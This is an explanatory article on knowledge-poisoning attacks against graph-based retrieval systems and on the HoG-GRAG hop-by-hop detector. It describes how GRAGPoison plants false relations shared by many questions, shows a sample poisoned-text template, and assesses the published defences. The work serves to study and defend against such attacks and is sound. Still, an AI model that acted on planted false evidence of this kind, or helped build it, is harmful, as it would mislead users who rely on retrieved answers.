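# Checking each hop of a multi-hop question to catch poisoned evidence in graph-based retrieval

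## How a system answers a multi-hop question from a graph, and how false evidence gets in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches text from a collection of documents and a large language model uses that text to answer a question. GraphRAG variants first turn the documents into a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities joined by named relations. Both rely on documents that strangers may have written, so an attacker can add false documents to make the system give wrong answers. This attack is called knowledge poisoning. One defence splits a complicated question into simple ones and checks the evidence for each in turn, because a false fact often fits badly with the true facts around it.

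### From documents to a graph

Plain RAG has two steps, retrieval and generation, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes formally. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers. A retriever then ranks the texts by how close their numbers are to the question's and keeps the top few, say five. The language model receives the question and those texts and writes an answer. This suits collections far larger than the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. It works well when a few records contain the answer, but *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) points out that it does badly on questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are.

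Edge and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built their own GraphRAG for those broad questions. ("Microsoft GraphRAG" below means this implementation; "GraphRAG" alone means the family.) During indexing, before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, and a language model lists the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. Longer chunks need fewer calls to the model, but the model then misses more of the information early in the chunk. In one of their examples, a news passage reports that Quantum Systems acquired the chip maker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip's shares have now begun trading. The model describes the relationship as Quantum Systems having owned NeoChip from 2016 until it went public. This goes slightly beyond the passage, because a graph of this kind contains a model's paraphrase of the documents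 and some inference.

Next the software merges mentions with exactly the same name into one node, and repeated statements of a relationship into one edge, weighted by the number of repeats. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely linked groups in a network, then divides the graph into communities and those into smaller communities. The language model writes a summary of each.

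For a broad question, the system gives the community summaries to the model in batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores it for helpfulness from 0 to 100, and a final call combines the highest-scoring ones. Microsoft's documentation page *Local Search* describes a different method for questions about particular people or places. The system finds entities whose descriptions resemble the question, follows their edges to connected entities and relationships, and gathers the related community summaries and original chunks. It ranks all this material and trims it to fit one context window. The entities and relationships that remain are the retrieved subgraph, and the model answers from them and the accompanying text.

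*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) drops the communities. Its index gives every entity and relation one or more short search keys and a summary paragraph. A language model extracts two kinds of keyword from the question: names of specific things and broader themes. The software matches the names against entities and the themes against relations, then adds the immediate neighbours of the matches. According to the benchmark study *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), the software next trims the result to a token budget, traces the remaining entities and relations back to their source chunks, and merges those chunks into the context.

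New documents are also cheaper to add. LightRAG runs the same extraction on the new text and takes the union of the old and new nodes and edges, with no rebuilding. Guo and colleagues write that this enriches the graph without conflicts. But a union of two sets keeps every contradiction between them, and the procedure they describe has no step that looks for one. (The software has also changed since the paper. By May 2026 the code page, HKUDS's *LightRAG*, listed four selectable ways of cutting text into chunks, so a published result for "LightRAG" belongs to a version and a configuration.)

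A graph does not clearly give better answers to factual questions. Edge and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both used language models to compare answers for qualities such as comprehensiveness and diversity. *ConRAG* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on three sets of multi-hop questions, with some figures taken from an earlier evaluation. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, ordinary RAG averaged 37.5%, LightRAG 37.1% and Microsoft GraphRAG 35.7%. Some other graph methods did clearly better, and LightRAG slightly outperformed ordinary RAG with a different model. These systems make many mistakes even without an attacker, which matters when scoring attacks.

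### Questions with more than one hop

A multi-hop question requires several linked facts to answer, and each link is a hop. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The question doesn't name the singer, so a reader has to find out that he is Thom Yorke before looking up his birthday. The question asked at each hop is a sub-question. "Thom Yorke" is an intermediate answer because it answers the first sub-question and becomes part of the second.

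An invented example will serve from here on. The question is: "In what year was the town where Ada Lindqvist was born founded?" The documents contain two true facts, that Ada was born in Norrvik and that Norrvik was founded in 1621. Written out in order, the sub-questions, answers and supporting evidence make up the hop trace:

| Hop | Sub-question | Answer | Evidence in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
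| 1 | In what town was Ada Lindqvist born? | Norrvik | Ada Lindqvist, born in, Norrvik |
| 2 | In what year was Norrvik founded? | 1621 | Norrvik, founded in, 1621 |

Neither Microsoft GraphRAG nor LightRAG normally produces such a trace. Each retrieves a subgraph for the whole question and leaves the model to join the facts. In LightRAG, the name "Ada Lindqvist" would match her node, and Norrvik would be retrieved as her neighbour. The founding year could come from Norrvik's description or through a keyword about the founding of towns. To inspect the hops, a defence has to split the question itself or get the sub-questions from somewhere else, then run them one after another.

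A system can also reach the right answer without making every hop. If the retrieved subgraph contains only one town with a founding year, a model could answer "1621" without establishing where Ada was born. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem using probabilities. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, and the hops are independent, it gets a chain of k hops right with probability at most p to the power k, which is about 0.51 for three hops at p = 0.8. A model that guesses the last hop directly succeeds with some probability r, which does not shrink as the chain grows. Trivedi and colleagues therefore call for connected reasoning, in which no sub-question can be answered correctly without the answers it depends on. Because a model can skip hops, a correct final answer gives a hop-by-hop defence only weak evidence that the earlier hops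 were sound.

### What the attacker can do

Now suppose someone adds a page to the collection saying that Ada Lindqvist was born in Sundby. The extraction model processes it like any other page and writes a new relation (Ada Lindqvist, born in, Sundby). Because the name matches exactly, Microsoft GraphRAG attaches this relation to the same node as the true one, and the graph now lists two birthplaces for Ada. Five pages with the same claim would give the false edge more weight than one would.

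The attacker's false birthplace, Sundby, may not fit the next hop, because the retrieved subgraph may hold no founding year for it. Or retrieval may return both the true and the false birthplace, so the first sub-question has two answers when it should have one.

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes HoG-GRAG (Hop-wise Guard for GraphRAG), which treats a hop with no answer or several answers as a sign of poisoning.

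Getting the false page into the collection need not be hard. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia edits, fake news sites and hostile websites as ways into a collection drawn from the open internet, and insiders as a way into a company's collection. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. When they planted five texts for each target question among about 2.7 million clean ones, plain RAG gave the answer they wanted for 97% of the questions they targeted in the public dataset Natural Questions. Each planted text had to be picked up by the retriever for the target question and lead the model to give the desired answer.

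To poison a graph, an attacker also needs the extraction model to turn the planted text into a relation. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model sometimes omits the false claim, or extracts the true account instead when both appear in the same passage. The paper's attack, GRAGPoison, works around this by planting false relations that several questions share.

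Work in this area makes much the same assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, known as the threat model. In Liang and colleagues' model, the attacker can add documents to the clean ones, knows which questions to target, and has a language model to help write the documents. The attacker cannot see the clean documents or the graph, and does not control any part of the indexing, retrieval or answering. Zou and colleagues also test an attacker who can read the retriever's internal parameters but not change them. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues adopt Liang and colleagues' model and state the assumption their own defence depends on, which is that the attacker adds false relations but does not remove true ones, so "Ada, born in, Norrvik" is still somewhere in the graph.

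That assumption slightly favors the defender. Anyone who can edit a Wikipedia page to insert Sundby can delete Norrvik in the same edit, and the true fact then survives only if another document repeats it. Even if it stays in the graph, it may not be in the retrieved subgraph. In their experiments, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues set both Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG to retrieve the top five entities and top five relationships for each question. With so few places, a well-written false relation can displace the true one.

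### Scores and test questions

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. For Zou and colleagues, that result is one particular wrong answer, chosen in advance. Liang and colleagues use this targeted version and an untargeted one, in which any answer other than the correct one counts. For example, an untargeted attack succeeds if the system answers Ada's question with any year but 1621. Read literally, their formula also counts a refusal to answer as a success for the attacker.

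The untargeted version can count wrong answers that the attack did not cause. In the table that Zhu and colleagues compiled, Microsoft GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini gave an answer containing the correct one on only 16.5% of the MuSiQue questions. By the same test, an attack that planted nothing would have a success rate of 83.5% on those questions. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack.

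A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned questions that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean questions that it flags. Studies can count as poisoned either all questions with planted text behind them or only those on which the planted text did damage. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues count only the damaging cases. An operator cannot work out from these two rates alone how many alarms will be genuine, because that also depends on how many questions are poisoned. For example, if 10 of 1,000 questions are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 8% (all invented figures) raises about 87 alarms, of which 8 are correct.

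Clean accuracy is accuracy on questions that nobody attacked, measured with the defence running. It shows how much the defence harms normal use, since a false alarm may lead the system to discard good evidence. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report it as "answer match" on benign questions. They had already removed the questions that the system got wrong, so accuracy starts at 100% and their figure measures how much the defence lowers it, not how accurate the system is on questions in general.

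Most of the questions come from two public datasets. HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, which crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 by hand and found that 42% were chains like Ada's, while others required comparing two things. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which Trivedi and colleagues built by joining single-hop questions and filtering out pairs that a model could answer by shortcut. Each MuSiQue question comes with its sub-questions and intermediate answers.

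HotpotQA has no sub-questions of its own, so researchers take them from BREAK, a dataset of 83,978 questions that crowd workers split into ordered steps. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues introduced it in *Break It Down* (2020). BREAK covers 10,575 HotpotQA questions and uses "#1" as a placeholder for the answer to the first step. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes that BREAK doesn't include correct answers for the intermediate steps. An experimenter can therefore check the intermediate answer "Norrvik" against the dataset when using MuSiQue, but only the final answer "1621" when using HotpotQA with BREAK.

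## GRAGPoison: an attack on shared relations, and the defences first tried against it

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues designed for plain retrieval, plants texts that state a wrong answer to a particular question. When Liang and colleagues tried it on MuSiQue, it succeeded on 88.4% of questions with plain retrieval but only 57.6% with GraphRAG. They attribute the difference to how GraphRAG builds and searches its graph. Their own attack, GRAGPoison, exploits those two steps and raises the success rate against GraphRAG on MuSiQue to 89.2%.

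### Why a planted answer does worse on a graph

A PoisonedRAG-style attack on Ada's question would plant text giving 1834 as the founding year of the town where she was born. Plain retrieval passes this text to the language model word for word. The text closely resembles the question, so the retriever ranks it highly, and it contains a direct answer, so the model doesn't need to combine facts. Five such texts can fill all five places, so that the model receives no other text.

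A graph-based system first uses a model to extract entities and relations from the text. This is difficult here because the text gives a date for a town without naming it. The model might link 1834 to Ada, create a separate node for "Ada's birthplace", or leave the claim out. In each case, the relation (Norrvik, founded in, 1621) stays unchanged. Making the text resemble the question also helps the attack much less, because the system compares the question, or keywords from it, with entities and relations instead of whole passages.

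The search also brings in the neighbours of Ada's node, so the context can include Norrvik and its true founding year alongside the planted answer. In Liang and colleagues' test, the model still gave the planted answer more than half the time. One likely reason is that Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG both add original text chunks to the context, so a planted passage can still reach the model whole if an entity in it matches.

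### One false relation for many questions

GRAGPoison attacks a relation used to reach the final answer, rather than the answer itself. The founding-year question depends on (Ada Lindqvist, born in, Norrvik), as would questions about the river that runs through Ada's home town or about its mayor. If the system takes Sundby as Ada's birthplace, it gets all of these questions wrong, even though the attacker has written nothing about rivers or mayors.

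The attacker therefore first works out which relations the target questions depend on, then looks for a small set that covers all the questions. The attacker usually can't see the graph but can infer a lot about it from the questions. For example, anyone who reads "the town where Ada Lindqvist was born" can guess that the graph has a birthplace relation for Ada. PoisonedRAG needs new texts for each question, so 100 questions at five texts each take 500 texts. Liang and colleagues report that GRAGPoison needs less than 68% as much planted text as earlier attacks.

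To replace the chosen relation, the attacker then plants text that contradicts it and asserts a false one between two named entities, which is the kind of statement an extraction model is meant to pick out. The false birthplace is then stored alongside the true one on Ada's node, where retrieval for any question about her can reach it.

The graph now contains two birthplaces, and the system may still use the true one. GRAGPoison therefore adds supporting relations that connect Sundby to other entities, which makes Sundby more likely to be kept when the system ranks and trims its material. In Microsoft GraphRAG, the extra edges can also put Sundby and Ada in the same community, and the system's own language model may then repeat the false birthplace in a community summary. The attack presents all of this in coherent prose, so it reads like an ordinary document.

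Liang and colleagues call the overall result a paradox because building a graph weakens the older attacks but also creates shared relations. An attacker who corrupts one of those relations can affect many questions at once.

### How often the attack works

The following figures from Liang and colleagues use the untargeted measure, which counts any wrong answer as a success for the attack. Besides the 89.2% on MuSiQue, GRAGPoison succeeded on 96.4% of a set of cyber-security questions. Cyber-security probably suits the attack because different questions may depend on the same relation. For example, how to detect a piece of malware and how to block it may both depend on which technique it uses, so one false relation would make both answers wrong.

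These rates are therefore not comparable with Zou and colleagues' targeted 97% for plain retrieval.

Longer questions were no safer. The attack succeeded on 87.8% of 130 three-hop questions, which is within the margin of error (nearly 6 percentage points either way) of the result for MuSiQue as a whole. If anything, a longer chain should help the attacker, since it offers more relations to choose from and one false relation can be enough.

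PoisonedRAG appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, but the GRAGPoison paper's numbers may not have been peer reviewed. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues cite it as a preprint in a paper for a July 2026 conference. Their experiments are a partial check on it, because they rebuilt the attack from its description and ran it on two GraphRAG systems.

### Rewriting the question

Liang and colleagues tried five defences, none of which checks the hops one at a time. The simplest is paraphrasing, in which a language model rewords the question before retrieval in the hope that planted text tuned to the original wording will no longer match.

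Paraphrasing took between 0 and 2.9 percentage points off GRAGPoison's success rate. (This test and the next one assumed a stronger attacker than usual, one who knows the graph. Without a defence, that attacker succeeded on 81.1% to 98.2% of questions.)

GRAGPoison doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question, which is the weakness this defence targets. A paraphrase has to keep the question's meaning, so it still has to refer to Ada Lindqvist. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, who repeated the test, told their paraphrasing model to preserve the question's intent and all its key entities. "When was Ada Lindqvist's birthplace established?" leads to the same node as the original question, and the false birthplace is attached to that node. A paraphrase that was too loose to lead there would probably fail to retrieve the true birthplace too.

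### Letting the model use what it already knows

GraphRAG systems normally instruct the language model to answer only from the retrieved evidence. The second defence, knowledge referencing, also lets the model use facts it learned in training. If those facts include Ada's birth in Norrvik, the model might reject Sundby.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, this lowered the attack's success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points, slightly more than paraphrasing did. The defence can help only when the model already knows the answer, but people mostly build retrieval systems for documents the model doesn't know, such as company records or recent news. Even when the model has relevant knowledge, either that knowledge or the document may be out of date, so always relying on the model's knowledge would produce wrong answers about recent facts.

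Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues re-tested both defences to show that GraphRAG needed a new defence. They had GPT-5 mini write the poisoned text, with at least one false hop per question, and rebuilt each graph with that text included. For each system and dataset, they kept 300 questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The table gives the attack success rate with each defence running and, in brackets, the number of the 300 questions on which the defence stopped the attack, calculated from that rate.

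| System and questions | Paraphrasing | Model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 93.67% (19) | 100% (0) |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 90.33% (29) | 100% (0) |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 90.67% (28) | 96.33% (11) |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 100% (0) | 98.67% (4) |

The success rate without a defence is 100% in every row because Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues excluded every question on which the attack failed. The high percentages in the table therefore show how few of the attack's successes the defences prevent, not how often the attack works.

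This way of choosing questions can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose the attack works half the time on 40 borderline questions. About 20 will go wrong on the first run and enter the test set, and if the experimenters ask those again, about 10 will come out right with no defence at all. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues ran their pipelines at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next word each time, so the answering model should have varied little. But a rewritten question can change which five entities and five relationships the system retrieves, and sometimes the change will lead to a right answer by chance. The researchers report no control run that would separate these chance corrections from real protection. Their selection of questions may partly explain why paraphrasing cut the success rate by up to 9.67 points in their test and by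 no more than 2.9 in Liang and colleagues'. When a test set also includes attacks that failed, rewriting the questions can turn some of those into successes, which offsets the chance corrections.

The selection puts knowledge referencing at a disadvantage in one respect, because the test set contains only questions on which the model had already followed the false evidence. It excludes those the model answered correctly despite the poison, perhaps because it had partly learned the answer in training.

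Still, the public datasets were a fair test of this defence. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, which language models are trained on, yet with Microsoft GraphRAG the defence rescued none of 600 questions. The answering model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A larger model would know more of the answers and might do better, but no model can recall facts from a company's private files that it wasn't trained on.

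### Looking for odd text

A third defence examines the documents before they cause any harm. It gives each passage a perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the text. For a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) ).

For example, if the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A filter flags passages whose perplexity falls on the wrong side of a set threshold.

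Whether a filter should treat high or low perplexity as suspicious depends on the kind of attack it is meant to catch. Some attacks on language models use strings generated by an optimisation program, which look like gibberish and have very high perplexity. Text written by a language model tends to have low perplexity, because its words are ones that such a model would predict. GRAGPoison's text is of this second kind, but much of the clean text might also have low perplexity. Encyclopaedia articles are written in a regular style, and a model trained on them will predict their wording well.

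Researchers usually score such a filter by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen poisoned passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Liang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.53 when GPT-4o generated the poisoned text and 0.68 when a Llama model did. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues generated the poisoned text with GPT-5 mini, computed perplexity with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, and measured 0.54 on MuSiQue and 0.64 on HotpotQA.

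Even the best of these is too weak to use. As a rough estimate, if the scores of clean and poisoned passages form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 8% of clean passages would catch about 23% of the poisoned ones at an AUC of 0.68. At an AUC of 0.54 it would catch about 10%, barely more than the 8% that random flagging would catch. In a collection of a million documents, the operator would throw away about 80,000 good ones and keep most of the poisoned ones.

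The gap between 0.53 and 0.68 also suggests that an attacker can largely escape the filter by using a different model to write the text. The filter also can't check whether a passage is true. The false sentence "Ada Lindqvist was born in Sundby" is ordinary English and about as predictable as the true one, so the error can only be found by comparing the sentence with other facts.

### Scoring the source

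The most effective defence Liang and colleagues tested used provenance, the record of which source each piece of evidence came from. It gave each text a trust score for the system to take into account, which reduced GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%.

This was a simulation, however, and the experimenters assigned the scores themselves, knowing which texts were poisoned. An operator doesn't know this, and the difficulty is finding it out. The experimenters could have used the same knowledge to delete the poisoned texts and end the attack, so the remaining 45.7% depends on how they set the scores and how the system used them. The experiment gives a reason to look for good provenance information, but it doesn't show how well real scores would work.

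Real scores would have to come from something like a website's reputation or a page's editing history. Such scores are useful when the trustworthy sources form a short list, as they do for the building-regulations system discussed later. They are less useful for Wikipedia, where the false birthplace and the true one may come from the same site or even the same page. An attacker inside a company would write to its collection from an account the system already trusts.

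### Asking the same question again

The remaining defence is the closest to a hop-by-hop check because it looks for inconsistency. The system answers the question three times and compares the reasoning behind the answers. Differences may mean that something is wrong with the evidence. In Liang and colleagues' tests, this defence stopped about 10% of attacks on two datasets and none on the cyber-security questions. They give no figure for MuSiQue.

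Repetition is good at revealing mistakes that vary from run to run, but here the mistake comes from the retrieved evidence, which is the same every time. If the subgraph contains a false relation giving Ada's birthplace as Sundby, along with supporting relations around Sundby, the model will reason through Sundby in all three runs and give a consistent account.

Suppose that, given the retrieved evidence, each run independently follows the false relation with probability q and otherwise follows the true one. The three runs then disagree with probability 1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q), which is 75% at q = 0.5, 27% at q = 0.9 and about 3% at q = 0.99. A detection rate of about 10% corresponds to q near 0.965. The check is therefore weakest when the poison is most persuasive, and GRAGPoison adds its supporting relations to make the poison persuasive. The formula also applies to clean questions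 that the model finds hard. If the model switches between two readings of good evidence from run to run, the check raises a false alarm.

A majority vote would increase the error rate on such questions. If each run goes wrong with probability 0.9, at least two of three go wrong with probability 0.97.

Splitting the question can reveal a conflict that the answer to the full question hides. "In what year was the town where Ada Lindqvist was born founded?" asks for one year. A model that finds both Norrvik and Sundby in its evidence has to choose one of them to reach that year, and the answer "1834" doesn't show that it chose. If the model is asked only "In what town was Ada Lindqvist born?" and told to list every answer that the evidence supports, it can return both towns. The conflict then appears in a single answer, so detecting it doesn't depend on the model giving different answers across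 runs.

The second sub-question can also expose the false fact if the subgraph has no founding year for Sundby. A model that handles the question as a whole can overlook this gap and use another town's year. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues argue more generally that the earlier defences work on whole questions or passages, while the damage is in the relations between facts.

GRAGPoison's supporting relations are of little help to the attacker at this second step. They make Sundby look important, but none of them has to state when the town was founded. Under Liang and colleagues' measure, an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can succeed without supplying a founding year. To make the system say "1834", however, the attacker has to add that date to the graph, which also gives the second sub-question an answer.

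## HoG-GRAG's detector: flagging a hop with no answer or several

HoG-GRAG, the hop-by-hop defence, examines the retrieved subgraph before the language model answers the whole question. It raises an alarm if any sub-question has no supported answer or more than one.

### The procedure

The detector starts from a question q and the subgraph G that the GraphRAG system retrieved for it. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues give the procedure as a short loop:

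1. Split q into an ordered list of sub-questions, one for each hop.
2. Take the first sub-question as it stands. In each later one, replace the placeholder with the answer from the hop before.
3. Have a language model list every answer to the sub-question that G supports.
4. If the list is empty or has more than one entry, stop, report poisoning and give the number of the hop.
5. If the list has exactly one entry, keep it and go on to the next hop.
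6. If every hop passes, report no poisoning.

An empty list is a hop failure, and a list of two or more is a hop ambiguity. Because the loop stops at the first problem, every alarm has just one of these two causes. Here is the procedure on Ada's question, once with clean evidence and twice with poisoned evidence:

| Evidence in the subgraph | Answers at hop 1 | Answers at hop 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
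| Ada born in Norrvik; Norrvik founded in 1621 | Norrvik | 1621 | No alarm |
| Ada born in Sundby; Norrvik founded in 1621 | Sundby | None | Hop failure at hop 2 |
| Ada born in Norrvik; Ada born in Sundby; Norrvik founded in 1621 | Norrvik, Sundby | Not reached | Hop ambiguity at hop 1 |

In the second row, the system did not retrieve the true birthplace, so the second sub-question becomes "In what year was Sundby founded?" The subgraph still contains the date 1621, but that date belongs to Norrvik, so the model should return nothing.

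The repair procedure begins at the flagged hop, which only roughly indicates where the false evidence is. In the second row, the attacker falsified hop 1 but the detector flagged hop 2. Conversely, text planted about Norrvik's founding might push Ada's birthplace out of the subgraph, leaving hop 1 without an answer even though nobody had tampered with it.

The detector tries to answer every sub-question from the subgraph that the system already retrieved for the whole question. A failure at hop 2 therefore means that the founding year is missing from that subgraph, though it may well be elsewhere in the graph.

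The loop also passes only one answer from each hop to the next. This suits chains like Ada's, but "Which is older, the town where Ada was born or the town where her husband was born?" needs two earlier answers in its last step. Other questions need a list halfway through. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The correct answer to the first step is a list of countries. HoG-GRAG's rule would treat that list as an ambiguity and flag the question, even if the evidence was clean.

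### Why the model has to list every answer

Because of how the attack is worded, Step 3 depends on instructions that would be strange in an ordinary question-answering system. In Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues' version of GRAGPoison, the main planted text follows a fixed pattern: the word "Now", a denial of the true relation, the false relation, and a convincing reason. For Ada it might read: "Now, Ada Lindqvist was not born in Norrvik. Ada Lindqvist was born in Sundby. A newly discovered parish register confirms this." Three supporting texts connect Sundby to other entities, and each repeats that Sundby is Ada's birthplace.

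Most readers, and a language model with the usual instructions, would treat the main text as a correction and answer "Sundby". The detector would then find only one answer at hop 1 and miss the conflict.

To prevent this, the instructions require the model to return every distinct answer that the context explicitly supports, even when other sentences contradict it. The model may not use its own knowledge, and it may not drop a candidate for being obscure or the wrong type. It must cite at least one piece of evidence for each answer and reply "NA" if there are no answers.

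With these instructions, the denial no longer hides Norrvik, as long as something in the subgraph still states that Ada was born there. The denial shouldn't count as support, because the instructions require an explicit match with the relation in the question. When the software merges repeated relations between Ada and Norrvik, one edge could end up with a description that both asserts and denies the birthplace, and the instructions cover that case too.

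Unpoisoned documents also contradict each other. A biography might mention that older reference books placed Ada's birth in Sundby. A company's files might include both last year's list of department heads and this year's. A careful reader would choose the right answer in each case, but HoG-GRAG would raise an alarm. The ban on filtering by type could also cause false alarms. If the graph also contained (Ada Lindqvist, born in, Sweden), the model might answer a question about a town with both "Norrvik" and "Sweden".

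The test collections came from fixed Wikipedia text, so they probably contain fewer outdated facts than a collection that people add to every week. This kind of false alarm may therefore be more common in practice than in the tests.

### How many poisoned questions it caught

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested the detector on the same poisoned questions as the older defences, 300 for each combination of system and dataset. They also drew 300 clean questions from each dataset. All the questions had two hops and came with ready-made sub-questions. GPT-4o mini built the graphs and answered the whole questions, while the newer GPT-5 mini answered the sub-questions.

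The true positive rate ranged from 70.67% to 82.67%, or 212 to 248 of the 300 poisoned questions. The false positive rate ranged from 6.33% to 9.33%, or 19 to 28 of the 300 clean ones. The differences between the false positive rates may be chance, since each has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the 12-point spread in true positive rates is too wide to be chance.

These results are much better than the perplexity filter's, but the comparison is loose because the filter classifies passages, while HoG-GRAG classifies questions. HoG-GRAG missed 17% to 29% of poisoned questions. Every hop in those questions had exactly one answer, so they need separate treatment.

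Hop failures accounted for between 70.71% and 83.96% of detections. If these percentages are shares of the poisoned questions that the detector caught, the first can only be 169 failures out of 239 detections, and the second 178 out of 212. That leaves 70 ambiguities in the first setting and 34 in the second, so the first had about twice as many ambiguities but nearly the same number of failures. The second setting also had the lowest detection rate of all.

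By the same arithmetic, the failure rule would have caught at least 56% of poisoned questions in one of these settings and 59% in the other, even without the ambiguity rule.

### Why missing answers outnumber double ones

This result seems odd at first because the attack leaves the true relations in the graph. Ada's node should therefore have two birthplaces, and ambiguity should be the usual sign of poisoning.

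The most likely explanation is that the false evidence crowds out the true evidence, because each question is limited to five entities and five relationships. The attack adds Sundby and three supporting entities, which make five with Ada. It also adds one false relationship and three supporting ones, leaving room for only one more. A correct answer needs two true relationships, Ada's birthplace and Norrvik's founding year. If the system retrieves everything the attacker planted, it must leave out at least one of these, and some hop may then have no answer.

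This explanation is an inference from the attack's template and the retrieval limits. The planted material won't always rank so high, and entity descriptions can contain facts missing from the retrieved relations. It would be easy to test the explanation by raising the limit from five to, say, twenty. If crowding out is the cause, many of the failures should turn into ambiguities.

The sparsity of the graphs probably contributed. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report that Microsoft GraphRAG's graph had 15,073 entities and 9,647 relations for MuSiQue, and 9,963 entities and 5,192 relations for HotpotQA. LightRAG's graphs were about the same size. Since each relation joins two entities, the average entity had only 1.0 to 1.3 relations. When an attacker diverts the chain to Sundby in a graph this sparse, there is a good chance that the graph doesn't include Sundby's founding year. A graph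 built from the whole of Wikipedia would have a founding year for most towns. The second hop would then find an answer for the wrong town more often, leaving the detector with fewer of the failed hops that make up most of its detections.

The choice of test questions may also favour failures. If the system retrieves both Norrvik and Sundby, the answering model will sometimes correctly choose Norrvik, and the experimenters then leave the question out of the poisoned set. If the system retrieves only Sundby, the model will nearly always be wrong and the question stays in. The set therefore contains a larger share of questions with missing true evidence than the attack produces overall.

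Overlooked evidence can't explain most of HoG-GRAG's failures, although models in graph-based systems often miss evidence that was retrieved. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG (2026)* reports that the retrieved context contained the answer for 77.2% of MuSiQue questions, but a model with 8 billion parameters answered only 23.6% correctly. In HoG-GRAG's tests, however, the clean and poisoned questions came from the same pool of correctly answered questions, and the same model read the evidence for both. It raised alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean questions and more than 70% of the poisoned ones.

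### Clean questions that might raise an alarm

The false positive rate is the result least likely to hold elsewhere, because the system had already answered every clean question in the test correctly. If retrieval misses Norrvik's founding year, the system will usually get Ada's question wrong. The test then excludes that question, although it is the kind of clean question that would cause a hop failure.

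This filter can remove most of a dataset. In the comparison that Zhu and colleagues compiled, LightRAG with GPT-4o mini gave an answer containing the correct one for 47.8% of HotpotQA questions and only 18.1% of MuSiQue questions. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues used different samples and settings, so the share they discarded is unknown. As a rough illustration, suppose a system answers 20% of clean questions correctly, and the detector flags 8% of those and half of the rest (the half is an invented figure). The overall false positive rate would be about 42%.

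Some of those alarms would be useful, since the answers are wrong. But poison didn't cause the errors, so the repair procedure would search for false evidence that doesn't exist.

Models can also skip hops and still answer correctly. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and their hand-checked sub-questions. Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the correctly answered questions had at least one sub-question that the system got wrong.

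One of their questions asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film this was, it replied *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching words near the band's name. The wrong film alone wouldn't trigger HoG-GRAG's detector, which counts the answers at each hop and doesn't check whether they are right. But the detector would then insert *True Lies* into the second sub-question, which would have no answer because the documents would contain no promotion for that film.

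Current models are far better at reading comprehension than the ones in that test, but a recent measurement gives an even higher rate. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) ran GPT-4.1 mini on 2,417 MuSiQue questions with two to four hops. The model wrote one sub-question at a time and received three text passages for each. A small trained classifier then flagged each hop whose required fact it judged missing from the passages retrieved so far. Accuracy was 68.7% when the classifier flagged no hop and 8.5% when it flagged four. From their counts, about 70% of the correctly answered questions had at least one flagged hop.

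That is at least roughly eight times HoG-GRAG's false positive rate, and several things could account for the gap. The classifier disagreed on about one hop in five with the language-model judge that labelled its training data. It also read only the first 1,500 characters of its input, so it could miss a fact further down. The questions included longer chains, and the answering model may have relied on facts from its training, a practice GraphRAG systems discourage.

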